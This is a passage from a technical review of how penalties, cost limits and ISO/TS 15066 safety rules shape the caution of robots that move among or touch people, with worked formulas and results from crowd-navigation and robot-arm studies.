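On 2,249 recorded merging situations, the share of planned paths that hit someone fell from 39.8% to 21.5% after this training. Planned progress over the next 3.84 seconds rose from 2.14 to 2.35 metres. Pang and colleagues also ran 600 trips in a simulated warehouse, hospital and office. The robot's success rate rose from 57.5% to 63.3%, and its rate of collisions with pedestrians fell from 25.0% to 14.7%.

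The same figures imply that the share of trips in which the robot neither arrived nor hit a pedestrian rose from 17.5% to 22.0%, and from 16.5% to 23.5% in the hospital. The robot may have been stuck behind furniture on some of those trips, but some of the added safety probably came from its not reaching its destination. Because the robot learned all four skills together, the results cannot show how much the direction of walking contributed.

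A robot that can ask people to move needs a penalty for asking. In L2B, Nishimura and Yonetani set one for their beeping robot. If it beeps with someone less than a metre away, it loses 0.2 × (1 − d), with d in metres. If it comes within 20 centimetres of someone without beeping, it loses 0.5 × (0.2 − d). They chose the larger weight for closeness so that its penalty would exceed the one for beeping, but these formulas make it smaller. At a gap of 10 centimetres, the robot loses 0.18 if it beeps and 0.05 if it stays silent. They also describe the reward as penalizing both frequent path clearing and passive avoidance, but it does not penalize avoidance directly. A robot that takes a long detour loses at most 0.1 from its arrival reward of 1, apart from the effect of discounting.

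With 20 pedestrians, the beeping robot reached its goal in 90.6% of 500 runs, compared with 70.0% for the one that could only dodge. The robots differed in their possible actions as well as their rewards, so the penalty alone can't explain the gap. Nishimura and Yonetani then tried penalty weights on beeping from 0.1 to 0.4. With 15 pedestrians, a lower weight led to more arrivals because the robot cleared a shorter path through the crowd. With 20 pedestrians, it led to fewer, probably because people had little room to step aside. The best penalty for disturbing people therefore depends on how crowded the place is, and a robot that works in both a quiet ward and a busy entrance hall may need more than one.

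### Tasks that need closeness or touch

Some tasks require the robot to do what these penalties discourage. Suppose a robot earns R for handing a cup to a patient and loses P for any contact. A perfect handover in which their hands touch earns R − P. If P is larger than R, the robot does best by never offering the cup. Learning to be gentler doesn't help, because the penalty applies to successful handovers too.

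The designer has to replace the contact penalty with a cost for the harmful part of the contact, which differs from task to task:

- In a handover, the arm should slow down near the hand and press lightly. Closeness to the person receiving the object should cost nothing, while closeness to a bystander still might.
- A robot that guides someone must stay within reach of that person for the whole trip. A distance cost should leave that person out, or the robot will keep trying to escape from the person it is guiding.
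- Dressing involves long contact with the body. The danger is a sleeve that catches and pulls on a stiff shoulder, so the cost should depend on how hard the robot pulls and for how long.
- A feeding robot has to bring a spoon to the mouth. It needs very low limits on speed and force, and a cost for advancing when the person has turned away.

*Learning Contact-based Navigation in Crowds* (Morgenstein, Jiao and Sentis, 2023) applies the same idea to crowds so dense that a path without contact may not exist. They argue that a robot that stops suddenly in such a crowd can trip people and so do more harm than a light touch. Their cost is the measured contact force divided by 130 newtons, the average pain threshold for the lower leg in ISO/TS 15066, an industrial safety specification. In 360 simulated trials, the robot kept every contact below 130 newtons in 96% of trials with fewer than one person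 per square metre, 90% with exactly one, and 73% with more than one. The 73% includes trials where no safe path existed and the robot stopped without hurting anyone.

In more than a quarter of the densest trials, the robot pressed hard enough to cause pain. Morgenstein and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to feet and lower legs too close for the camera to see and to motors that could not stop the robot in time. Both problems are reasons not to use such a robot in a real crowd yet, though neither is a fault in the cost.

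A penalty proportional to force also penalizes the harmless contact that care work requires. Ten harmless touches of 13 newtons are penalized as much as one painful touch of 130 newtons, so a robot that dresses patients would lose reward throughout the task. Penalizing only force above a limit avoids this. The limit should be well below the pain threshold, since the robot will sometimes exceed the limit.

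### Stops that safety standards require

Industrial robots have to obey limits on distance and force that no reward can change. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the rule in ISO/TS 15066 for *speed and separation monitoring*, in which the robot must always be able to stop before a person reaches it. The smallest permitted gap is the *protective separation distance*:

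Sₚ = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z_d + Zᵣ

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives a worked example for a small robot arm that moves at 0.3 metres per second, takes 0.08 seconds to react and needs another 0.15 seconds to stop.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sₕ | How far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops, at 0.8 m/s | 0.184 m |
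| Sᵣ | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 0.024 m |
| Sₛ | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.023 m |
| C | How far a hand can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it | 0.080 m |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | 0.020 m |
| Zᵣ | Error in the robot's position | 0.020 m |
| Sₚ | Protective separation distance | 0.35 m |

The person's movement makes up more than half of the total. The calculation assumes the person moves at a slow 0.8 metres per second because the workspace is small. Himmelsbach and colleagues give 1.6 metres per second as the constant to use when the system does not track the person's speed, which would raise the distance to 0.53 metres. Stopping time matters just as much, and *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that a walking robot's stopping time depends on its gait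 and balance, so its designers have to assume the worst case they have measured.

*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) turns the rule into a speed limit that depends on the current gap, S. If a is the robot's braking deceleration, Tᵣ its reaction time, vₕ the person's speed towards it and C now covers all the fixed allowances, the limit is

v_max = √(vₕ² + (aTᵣ)² + 2a(S − C)) − aTᵣ − vₕ.

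For the same arm and a person approaching at 1.6 metres per second, the limit is 1.42 metres per second at a gap of two metres, 0.71 at one metre and 0.27 at half a metre. It reaches zero at about 25 centimetres. If the system measures that the person is standing still, the limit at half a metre rises from 0.27 to 1.08. ISO/TS 15066 permits calculating the limit from measured speeds, so even a strict safety rule can set different limits for people at the same distance.

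Many installations are cruder. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a laser scanner that monitors two zones. The robot slows steadily as someone crosses the outer zone and stops when they enter the inner one, whichever way they are walking. Himmelsbach and colleagues note that such systems usually cannot distinguish a worker from a passing robot vehicle, so the arm slows or stops for both. They propose using thermal cameras to distinguish people from vehicles. The needless stops for empty vehicles come from the sensor and the rule, not from anything the robot learned.

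No arm can hand over a tool while staying 25 centimetres away. For tasks like this, ISO/TS 15066 offers *power and force limiting*, which allows contact as long as the energy transferred stays below a limit for the part of the body involved. If the body part acts like a spring of stiffness k and can tolerate a force F, the highest permitted speed is

v_max = F/√(kμ), where 1/μ = 1/m_robot + 1/m_body.

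The two masses are those that effectively take part in the impact. Suppose a lower leg tolerates 130 newtons, has a stiffness of 60,000 newtons per metre and moves with an effective mass of 75 kilograms. A 50-kilogram robot could then touch it at up to 0.10 metres per second, and an arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms at up to 0.27 metres per second. Padding that cut the combined stiffness to a quarter would double both speeds. The designer of a robot meant to work in contact with people can therefore gain more from making it lighter and softer than from changing its reward.

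Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, report that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, added the content of ISO/TS 15066, including the separation formulas, to its Part 2. A factory that follows the standard must enforce these formulas whatever its robot has learned. One way is to build them into the controller, as *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) does. That controller predicts how small the gap would get while the robot was stopping, and keeps the robot slow enough for that gap to remain acceptable.

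A stop that the standard requires is not overcautious avoidance, because the robot had no permitted alternative. Lowering the collision penalty or retraining the policy will not remove such a stop, but better hardware may. If the arm in the example reacted and stopped in half the time, its separation distance at 1.6 metres per second would fall from 0.53 to 0.33 metres.

These rules do not cover the hospital delivery robot. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes healthcare robots and service robots in places open to the public from the scope of Part 1, and ISO (2025) excludes situations where the public has access from Part 2. Other safety requirements may still apply, and the separation formula is still a sensible way to estimate how much room a robot needs. But an engineer cannot cite the industrial standard to justify a delivery robot that stops two metres from a sleeping visitor.

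Where a safety rule does apply, the engineer should record both the speed the policy outputs and the maximum speed the rule allows. If the policy outputs 0.5 metres per second and the limit is 0.27, the rule has slowed the robot. If the policy outputs zero while the limit is 0.71, the policy or its forecasts caused the stop. The same rule should be active during training, or the policy will learn to rely on movements that the safety system later blocks.

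## Replacing the fixed penalty with a limit on cost

After deciding what counts as a cost, a designer still has to choose how much weight to give it. The right weight is hard to guess because its effect depends on how crowded the place is, how skilled the robot is and how much waiting matters. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead sets a limit on the cost, and the training algorithm searches for the weight that keeps the robot within that limit.

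The usual framework is the *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard model behind reinforcement learning, with states, actions and rewards, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost, which the program records separately from the reward, and a cost limit, d. Training looks for the policy π that

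maximizes J_r(π), subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_r(π) is the expected total reward per episode and J_c(π) the expected total cost. If a collision ends the episode and has a cost of 1, and everything else costs nothing, then J_c(π) is the collision rate. Setting d to 0.02 allows a collision in 2% of trips.

### Choosing a collision rate instead of a penalty

OpenAI argues for this approach with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well enough, the car may earn most by driving recklessly. With a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

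Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind that announcement, give two reasons for preferring a limit. First, a designer cannot work out before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. The break-even rule does not solve this, because it converts a tolerable risk per crossing into a penalty, while the collision rate per trip also depends on how many crossings the robot makes and how risky they are. The same penalty might cause very few collisions on a quiet ward and many during a shift change. Second, a fixed penalty does not account for safety during training, which matters most for robots that learn among real people.

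They also point out that a safety requirement usually has a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer. Suppose a delivery earns 1 and a collision carries a fixed penalty of 99. Going from two collisions per thousand trips to one is worth about 0.1 per trip, so the robot should accept detours that reduce the reward for every delivery by up to a tenth. If the designer instead sets a limit of two collisions per thousand trips and the robot already meets it, training gives it no reason to take those detours.

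Injuries to people probably don't have a saturation point, since the second visitor hit is hurt as badly as the first. The limit is better understood as the point where the hospital judges that more safety would mean losing too many deliveries. This still trades harm against deliveries, but a collision rate is easier to explain to patients, and to check, than a ratio of rewards.

Critics object that someone still has to define the cost, so a constraint only moves the problem of specifying good behaviour elsewhere. Ray and colleagues reply that separating what a robot should do from what it must not do helps, because a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building. This argument is persuasive for a factory arm but less so for a robot that dresses or feeds patients, where the difference between acceptable and harmful contact depends on the task.

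### How training finds the penalty

Most of the methods discussed here rewrite the constrained problem as a single expression, the *Lagrangian*:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The Lagrange multiplier, λ (lambda), is the penalty for each unit of cost. Training alternates between two steps. It first improves the policy as if λ were an ordinary fixed penalty, and then adjusts λ using the average cost C of recent episodes:

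λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d)).

The multiplier λ rises if the robot has exceeded its limit and falls if it has been safer than required. The step size α sets how quickly λ changes.

For example, a delivery robot might have a reward of 1 for arriving, a limit of 2% on its collision rate, a starting λ of 9 and a step size of 100.

| Update | Recent collision rate | Change in λ | New λ | New break-even risk |
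|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | +3 | 12 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 1% | −1 | 11 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 0% | −2 | 9 | 10% |

After the first update the robot gives up its riskiest crossings. It then collides less often than the limit allows, so the penalty falls and some of those crossings become worthwhile again. If the designer had fixed the penalty at 12, the robot would have remained extra cautious. If the robot continued to have no collisions, λ would reach zero after five more updates.

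Using the final value of λ as a fixed penalty would usually produce much the same policy. The method's advantage is that the designer doesn't have to guess that value.

Ray and colleagues tested constrained training on 18 simulated tasks in which robots moved among hazards and fragile objects, with no people present. The limit was 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. They scaled the results so that PPO, a standard algorithm without a constraint, scored 1 for reward and 1 for unsafe steps above the limit. Adding a Lagrange multiplier to PPO reduced the score for excess unsafe steps to 0.026 and the score for reward to 0.24.

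The robots had earned some of that lost reward by cutting through hazards, which they were not supposed to do. The loss is harder to justify for a simulated four-legged robot, which learned to run well without a constraint but earned almost no reward on average with one. Ray and colleagues conclude that the constrained algorithms struggled to teach it to walk safely. A robot that barely moves can stay within a limit on unsafe steps without learning its task, so a designer who checks only the number of unsafe steps could mistake this failure for success.

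### SoNIC's limit on intrusions

A limit on the collision rate gives the robot little to learn from. A collision registers only at the end of an episode, so it is hard to tell which of many earlier moves led to it. Rare collisions also make λ fluctuate. If the true rate is one collision per thousand trips and each batch has 100 trips, about 90% of batches contain no collision and lower λ. Most of the others contain exactly one, which gives an estimated rate ten times too high.

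Yao and colleagues therefore limit intrusions in their method, SoNIC. An intrusion occurs when the robot enters a zone around a person or around that person's predicted path. Intrusions happen far more often than collisions, and the robot can immediately link each one to the movement that caused it.

At each moment a separate network forecasts every person's next five positions, and conformal prediction sets a margin that should cover 90% of the forecast errors. With an adjustment rate of 0.1, the margin grows by nine centimetres whenever the person ends up outside it and shrinks by one centimetre otherwise, so it settles at a size that leaves the person outside about one time in ten. The robot receives the forecasts and the margins as input.

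SoNIC then draws zones around each person. One extends 25 centimetres beyond the distance at which the robot and the person would touch. Two more surround the person's next two predicted positions, and their width matches how far off the forecasts have been. The cost at each step is 2.5 times the robot's deepest intrusion, in metres, into any of these zones. The limit is an average cost of 0.4 per trip, which allows an average of 16 centimetres of intrusion summed over all the steps, such as four centimetres at each of four steps.

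The reward is separate. The robot gains 10 for arriving and 2 for each metre of progress, and loses 20 for a collision. One critic network estimates future reward and another estimates future cost. Training combines their estimates into one score for each action:

A = (A_r − λA_c)/(1 + λ).

A_r is the action's *advantage* in reward, which is how much more reward it leads to than the policy's average action in that state. A_c is the same comparison for cost. If cutting between two people has an A_r of 1 and an A_c of 0.5, its score is 0.5 when λ is 0.5, and the robot learns to do it more often. When λ is 3, the score is −0.125, and the robot learns to do it less often. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the training steps from growing as λ rises.

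### Fewer collisions and longer trips

Yao and colleagues trained several versions of the same robot and tested each one among 20 simulated people who did not react to it. Each figure below is an average over three training runs.

| Training | Arrived | Collided | Timeout rate | Travel time | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge for intrusions | 94.08% | 5.92% | 0.00% | 13.35 s | 19.88 m |
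| Fixed penalty for intrusions | 94.91% | 5.09% | 0.00% | 13.47 s | 20.02 m |
| Limit on the collision rate | 93.79% | 5.71% | 0.51% | 19.94 s | 26.32 m |
| Limit on intrusions | 96.93% | 2.93% | 0.13% | 17.54 s | 24.27 m |

Compared with the fixed penalty, the limit on intrusions reduced collisions by about 40%, but the average trip took 30% more time and covered 21% more distance. The robot almost never timed out, so its extra caution consisted mainly of detours.

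This trade-off would be worthwhile for many robots. But a designer who adopts a constraint to make an overcautious robot less cautious could end up with a slower robot. The constraint lets the designer choose how cautious the robot is, and Yao and colleagues chose a high level of caution.

The comparison also tests only one fixed penalty, equivalent to holding λ at 1. A larger penalty might have matched the constrained robot's results. When Yao and colleagues loosened the limit to 0.8, the robot took 13.6 seconds and collided in 5.44% of trips, close to the fixed penalty's results. Both methods can apparently produce a range of behaviour, and the constraint makes that behaviour easier to adjust.

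The version with a limit on the collision rate did worst. It collided in 5.71% of test trips, above its 3% limit, and was also the slowest. If it collided about as often during training, λ would have kept rising, which would explain why the robot grew slower. Yao and colleagues suggest that such policies may be too conservative to take the opportunities they get.

The advantage of limiting intrusions was larger in an unfamiliar crowd. When a fifth of the people could walk at up to two metres per second, faster than anyone in training, the constrained robot collided in 12.75% of trips and the one with a fixed penalty in 19.47%. A later paper, *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), added a test with people walking in tight groups. The constrained robot collided in 5.71% of those trips, compared with 16.88% for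 the version with no penalty for intrusions, but its trips took 20.2 seconds instead of 15.7.

Training enforces the limit only in the training crowd. Among the faster walkers, the constrained robot spent 6.82% of its time in people's future paths, up from 2.72%. After training, nothing adjusts λ to correct this, so a hospital cannot assume that a limit met in simulation will hold in its corridors.

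### Limits that are too strict

A cost limit can be as badly chosen as a penalty. Yao and colleagues tried five limits, with one training run and 1,250 test trips for each. With a limit of 0.4, the robot took 18.5 seconds on average and had 35 collisions. At 0.6, it took 16.2 seconds and had 38 collisions. At 0.8, the time fell to 13.6 seconds but collisions rose to 68.

They recommend the lowest limit at which training still converges. Based on their own figures, 0.6 seems better for most robots, because it saves more than two seconds per trip compared with 0.4, and a difference of three collisions in 1,250 trips could easily be chance. The robot trained at 0.4 met its limit, but its avoidance probably still fits the definition of overcautious. More training runs at each setting would show how reliable this comparison is.

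A limit can also be impossible to meet. Suppose inattentive people walk into the delivery robot on 0.5% of trips whatever it does, and the designer allows only 0.1%. In the earlier example, λ would rise by at least 0.4 at every update. The robot would eventually stop attempting deliveries but still exceed the limit, because people also walk into stationary robots, as they did in Malmir and colleagues' simulation. A λ that keeps rising is therefore a sign that the designer should reconsider the limit or the cost.

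### Averages that hide severe harm

A limit on average cost treats many slight intrusions and one serious intrusion alike. One robot might spend 16 steps of every trip one centimetre inside someone's zone. Another might stay out of people's zones on 99 trips, then spend 40 steps of the hundredth 40 centimetres inside one. Adding up the depth at each step, both robots average 16 centimetres per trip, which is SoNIC's limit.

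Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that limiting only the total cost can encourage riskier behaviour. They propose measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps as a share of the episode's length. In their illustration, two paths have similar total costs, but one has eight unsafe steps in a row and the other only three. The measure detects prolonged violations, but a designer would need a separate cost for force to detect a single hard blow, which lasts only a moment.

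Another remedy is to limit the average cost of the worst few percent of trips. This protects people better from rare accidents, but it can also increase avoidance. McCarthy and colleagues' agent had this kind of limit when it got stuck and took neither path to its goal.

### A multiplier that swings

The update rule can overshoot. While the robot exceeds its limit, λ keeps rising, even if the policy is already improving. By the time the cost falls to the limit, λ may be far too high, which makes the robot overcautious until enough safe episodes bring λ back down. Ray and colleagues note that a training run with large swings in cost can have the same average cost as a steady run but is clearly less desirable.

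Sometimes no value of λ gives the right behaviour. Suppose every crossing open to the delivery robot has a 4% risk and the limit is 2%. The robot could meet the limit by crossing on half its trips. But with a reward of 1, crossing is worthwhile only when λ is below 24, so the robot tends to switch between always crossing and always waiting as λ moves above and below 24. Its average risk over training may be close to the limit, but the designer installs the policy from a single moment in training, and that policy may always wait.

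Smaller updates to λ reduce the swings but take longer to correct a bad starting value. A designer should compare the collisions and completed trips of policies saved at several points in training, instead of just using the last policy.

### Causes that the multiplier cannot fix

Many constrained systems keep an ordinary collision penalty in the reward. SoNIC's penalty of 20 applies whatever the value of λ, but it is moderate compared with the rewards for progress and arrival. If a designer left in a penalty of 999 times the reward for a delivery, the robot would refuse any crossing with more than a 0.1% risk of collision. Its cost would be almost zero, so λ would fall to zero, but the remaining penalty would still keep the robot where it was.

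A fall in λ may also fail to help a robot that has learned to keep away from people. Once λ is zero, the cost no longer discourages an approach, but the hot stove effect can keep the robot from learning this, because it rarely approaches anyone. Yao and colleagues kept the random variation in the robot's actions constant throughout training, which should give it some chance of rediscovering a gap it had learned to avoid.

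Using separate critics for reward and cost can make overcaution easier to correct. If the robot avoids people because its cost critic's estimates are too high, lowering λ immediately reduces their influence. With a single critic trained on reward and penalty together, the robot would have to relearn those values from new encounters. Lowering λ does not reduce the effect of a collision penalty left in the reward, because the reward critic learns that penalty.

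Lowering λ also has the same drawback as lowering a fixed penalty, because it makes the robot bolder around everyone at once. It does not correct bad forecasts either. SoNIC widens its zones when its forecasts have been wrong, so poor predictions use up more of the cost allowance and can force the robot into longer detours.

### Constrained robot arms

Separate costs can allow a robot the contact its task needs. In *Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for a robot arm with limits on four costs: collisions of the arm's body, high speed at the tool, high joint speeds, and obstacles coming too close to the tool. The last cost applies only in Protective mode, which the arm uses while carrying things. In Engage mode, the tool may touch its surroundings, as it must to pick something up.

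In 20,000 simulated episodes, the arm succeeded 82.5% of the time in Engage mode, with body collisions in 0.82% of episodes. In Protective mode, it took longer detours and succeeded 67.3% of the time, with body collisions in 0.42% of episodes and violations of the tool's zone in 1.31%. Switching off the tool's cost when the task calls for contact avoids much of that caution, but the system has to choose the right mode, because a robot left in Protective mode could not complete a handover that required touch.

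Lee and colleagues also trained a version from scratch with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, without first teaching a network to recognise obstacles from camera data. It succeeded in only 10% of episodes in Protective mode and 11% in Engage mode. They call its behaviour overly conservative, yet its body collision rates were 2.51% and 6.48%, several times those of the full system. Loosening the cost limits to make this version bolder would probably have addressed the wrong fault, since better perception made the full system safer and more useful.

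The full system also guards against needless avoidance with a safety critic, of the kind Srinivasan and colleagues developed, which estimates the risk of a collision. The learned policy takes over fully only when that estimate exceeds 0.8. Otherwise, a precise conventional controller completes the movement, so caution learned in dangerous situations affects routine work less.

Moving obstacles remained difficult. In 50 simulated trials per condition, the arm never hit a stationary obstacle, but it hit one moving at 0.2 metres per second in 6% of trials and one moving at 0.4 metres per second in 36%. A person's hand can easily move faster than 0.4 metres per second.

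### General-purpose robot policies

Researchers have also applied constraints to *vision-language-action models*, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. *SafeDojo* (2026) compares several ways of making such a model safer on simulated tasks in which an arm moves objects around obstacles. SafeDojo and an earlier method, SafeVLA, both train the model under a cost constraint, but SafeDojo does this inside a learned video model that predicts the result of each movement, so the arm can practise without causing real collisions.

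The comparison reports both how often the arm completed its task and how often it did so without touching an obstacle. The second figure is useful for detecting overcaution, because a robot that stands still scores zero. These are the averages for obstacles placed near the target object:

| Method | Completed the task | Completed it without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating collision-free demonstrations | 52.1% | 39.0% |
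| Filtering unsafe movements as they occur | 32.4% | 28.5% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% |

The filter completed 88% of its finished tasks without a collision, the highest proportion, but it finished far fewer tasks. The proportion was about 83% for both SafeVLA and SafeDojo, so SafeDojo's lead came mostly from finishing more tasks. With obstacles farther from the target, SafeDojo completed 57.0% of tasks and SafeVLA 56.5%, with collision-free rates of 49.6% and 49.5%.

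SafeVLA may have become too cautious on the longest tasks. When there were obstacles near the target, it completed 38% of these tasks, compared with 45% for plain imitation, and its episodes averaged 525 steps rather than 465. Slower movement would explain both differences, but the averages don't show what the arm did in the extra steps.

SafeDojo also shows how much the multiplier's starting value can matter. On one task, starting at 0.2 gave 74% task success and 58% collision-free success, starting at 0.6 gave 36% and 26%, and starting at 0.1 gave 46% and 38%. The update rule should eventually correct a poor starting value, but training lasted only 20 to 100 updates. With a cost limit of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05, the multiplier can fall by at most 0.01 per update, so falling from 0.6 to 0.2 takes at least 40 updates. When training is short, the designer is therefore still partly setting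 the penalty by hand through the choice of starting value.

On the same task, with the multiplier starting at 0.3, letting it adapt gave 60% task success and 48% collision-free success, while holding it fixed gave 68% and 46%. Adapting it lowered task success by eight points and raised collision-free success by two points, a gain that may be due to chance.

In trials with a physical robot on five kinds of task, SafeDojo completed an average of 76% of tasks, and 70% without a collision, the highest averages of the methods tested. The number of trials was modest. The obstacles in all these tests were objects, so the results show how constraints affect caution in general but not how such a robot would behave around people.

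### Limits that fit the situation

A single limit on total cost can force a robot to trade one kind of safety against another. *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* (2026) sets separate limits for the parts of a task in which a robot must stay within a set distance of one person while navigating safely through a crowd. A designer can then tighten one limit without changing the others. The robot also cannot satisfy all the limits by keeping away from everyone, because falling too far behind its companion breaks one of them.

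The limit can also depend on what people are doing. Soualhi and colleagues describe a method by Zhu and colleagues that builds changing distance constraints into training to avoid both unsafe and overly cautious policies. A natural choice would be the protective separation distance, calculated from each person's measured speed. The robot would then give a hurrying nurse plenty of room but could still use the corridor beside a sleeping visitor.

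Training under these constraints still fixes how cautious the policy is. Yao and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of the five cost limits they compared. An alternative is to give the policy the penalty weight as an input and vary that weight between training episodes. The same network then learns to act boldly at low weights and carefully at high ones, and the operator can choose between these behaviours after training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) used policies of this kind.

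For the delivery robot, a weight of 4 would mean a break-even risk of 20%, and a weight of 99 a risk of 1%. The hospital could test a range of weights in its own corridors, starting with the most cautious, and choose the lowest one that keeps collisions within its limit. It could also vary the weight with the urgency of the delivery. Training on low weights should keep giving the network examples of successful crossings, making it less likely to forget how to cross as it learns to be careful.

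The drawback is that someone in a hurry can change how cautious the robot is. A porter whose robot keeps stopping because of a dirty sensor might turn the weight down, and the robot would then drive on without detecting people any better. The hospital would need to restrict the range of weights and record who changed them.

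## Testing whether a trained robot is overcautious

Designers can use penalties and cost limits to aim for a certain level of caution, but they need to test the robot to find out how cautious it has become. The test should show whether the robot gives up useful trips without making anyone safer, and help explain why.

No single measure can show whether a robot is overcautious. Yao and colleagues report seven measures for their benchmark, in which a robot has 50 seconds to reach its goal among 20 simulated people. The rates of arrival, collision and timeout add up to 100%. Travel time covers only the runs in which the robot arrived, while path length covers all runs, including those that ended early in a collision. Intrusion is the share of time steps in which the robot is in a place where someone is about to walk. Minimum distance is the average gap to the nearest person, measured only during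 intrusions.

An overcautious robot can score well on several of these measures. If it completes only the easiest crossings, its travel time looks short because timeouts are left out, which counting each timeout as 50 seconds corrects. If it keeps three metres away from everyone, it has no intrusions, so the minimum distance does not reflect the extra room. An engineer testing for overcaution should also log how much room the robot gives people who are in no danger.

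### Three rule-based planners in one crowd

Yao and colleagues also tested three planners that have no learned policy in this crowd, where nobody avoids the robot. One uses the social force model, one uses ORCA, and the third uses *model predictive control*, which optimises a short plan, carries out its first step and then plans again. The column for collisions per 100 arrivals is calculated from the rates beside it.

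| Planner | Arrived | Collided | Timeout rate | Collisions per 100 arrivals | Travel time | Path length | Intrusion | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social force | 15.60% | 21.44% | 62.96% | 137 | 30.2 s | 34.6 m | 3.78% | 0.42 m |
| ORCA | 67.84% | 27.52% | 4.64% | 41 | 22.8 s | 19.7 m | 1.10% | 0.50 m |
| Model predictive control | 73.76% | 25.52% | 0.72% | 35 | 19.1 s | 20.9 m | 11.91% | 0.43 m |

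The social force planner looks the most timid because it timed out most often, in 62.96% of runs, yet it still collided in 21.44%. A hospital needs a certain number of deliveries, so collisions per arrival matter more to it than collisions per attempt. The social force planner had more than three times as many collisions per arrival as either of the other planners.

The robot also kept moving for most of the 50 seconds in an average run that timed out. Its top speed was one metre per second, so it could cover about 30 metres in an average successful run and at most 50 in any other. To average 34.6 metres over all runs, it must have covered at least 30 metres in the average run that timed out. People who ignored it therefore had many chances to walk into it as it moved through the crowd without reaching its goal.

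ORCA had the lowest intrusion in the benchmark but the highest collision rate. It is designed for people who do half of the avoiding, and the people in this benchmark did none. The resulting collisions add little to its intrusion because each one takes only a moment. If the robot is in someone's way only in the last step of an 80-step run, its intrusion is 1.25%. SafeCrowdNav, a learned planner, had the highest intrusion, 14.09%, but collided in only 10.91% of runs. These results suggest that intrusion, which Yao and colleagues treat as a measure of politeness, is a poor substitute for counting collisions.

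The same planner can also be overcautious in one crowd and collide often in another. When people walked in tight groups, the social force planner's timeout rate fell to zero because it collided in 97.44% of runs. An engineer who tracked only timeouts would have thought the planner had improved. When the simulated people followed the social force model instead of ORCA, the social force planner timed out in 81.20% of runs and collided in 6.72%, while the ORCA planner's success rate rose to 92.56%.

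### Failures that look like caution

A robot that completes few tasks may be careful, or it may just be bad at them. To separate the two, *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts each run of a simulated robot arm into one of four outcomes, based on whether the arm succeeds and whether it breaks a safety limit, for example by pressing too hard or moving too close to something hot.

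| Model | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft (the strongest of four) | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% |
| ACT (the weakest) | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% |

More than half of the weaker model's failures broke a safety limit, compared with 29% of the stronger model's, so the weaker model was not more cautious. Overcautious avoidance would count as safe failure, but so would dropping a cup without hurting anyone. OpenVLA-oft's 37% figure for safe failure therefore does not show that it was overcautious.

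*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also records how far the arm gets. The arm *attempts* a task when its gripper comes within 10 centimetres of the relevant object, *commits* when it reaches a position where the action is about to happen, and *succeeds* when the action is complete. An arm that commits to a handover and then drops the cup lacks skill, whereas one that never attempts the handover may be avoiding the person, provided that it can make the same movement when nobody is there.

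HazardArena uses paired scenes to test whether a robot can tell dangerous tasks from harmless ones. Each dangerous scene has a harmless twin that requires nearly the same movement, such as putting a power bank on a tray instead of a stovetop. A robot that understands the danger should complete the harmless task and refuse the dangerous one. If it refuses both tasks, it is either overcautious or unable to do them.

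The models that Chen and colleagues tested were mostly not cautious enough. After training only on safe demonstrations, a model called π₀ completed 36% of harmless tasks and 33% of dangerous ones, and it committed to the dangerous action in 61% of runs. Adding an equal number of demonstrations in which the arm turned back cut dangerous completions to 4%, while harmless completions stayed at 36%. On a physical arm, the same change cut dangerous completions from 39.6% to 0.4%, and harmless ones rose from 46.0% to 47.4%. Success fell on some harmless tasks, such as handing safe objects to a mannequin of a baby, where it went from 89% to 83%, though a drop of that size could be chance.

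Chen and colleagues also tested a separate safety judge, a model that freezes the arm if it predicts harm from the scene. The larger of two judges, given both the image and the instruction, caught 83% of hazards and raised a false alarm in 14% of harmless scenes. The smaller judge, given only the image, caught every hazard because it flagged every scene. A test with only dangerous scenes would have given it a perfect score, even though it would have kept the robot from ever doing anything. Any test of caution around people therefore needs harmless scenes too.

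### Finding the cause

An engineer whose delivery robot keeps stopping can compare its behavior under different conditions to tell apart a penalty that is too high, a wrong forecast and over-generalized avoidance. The robot should first drive the same route with nobody on it. If it still stops, something other than people is causing at least some of the stops. The engineer should also check whether a hand-written safety rule caused them. If neither test explains the stops, the engineer can place boxes the size of people along the corridor. A robot that drives past the boxes but stops for people in the same positions is reacting to more than the available space.

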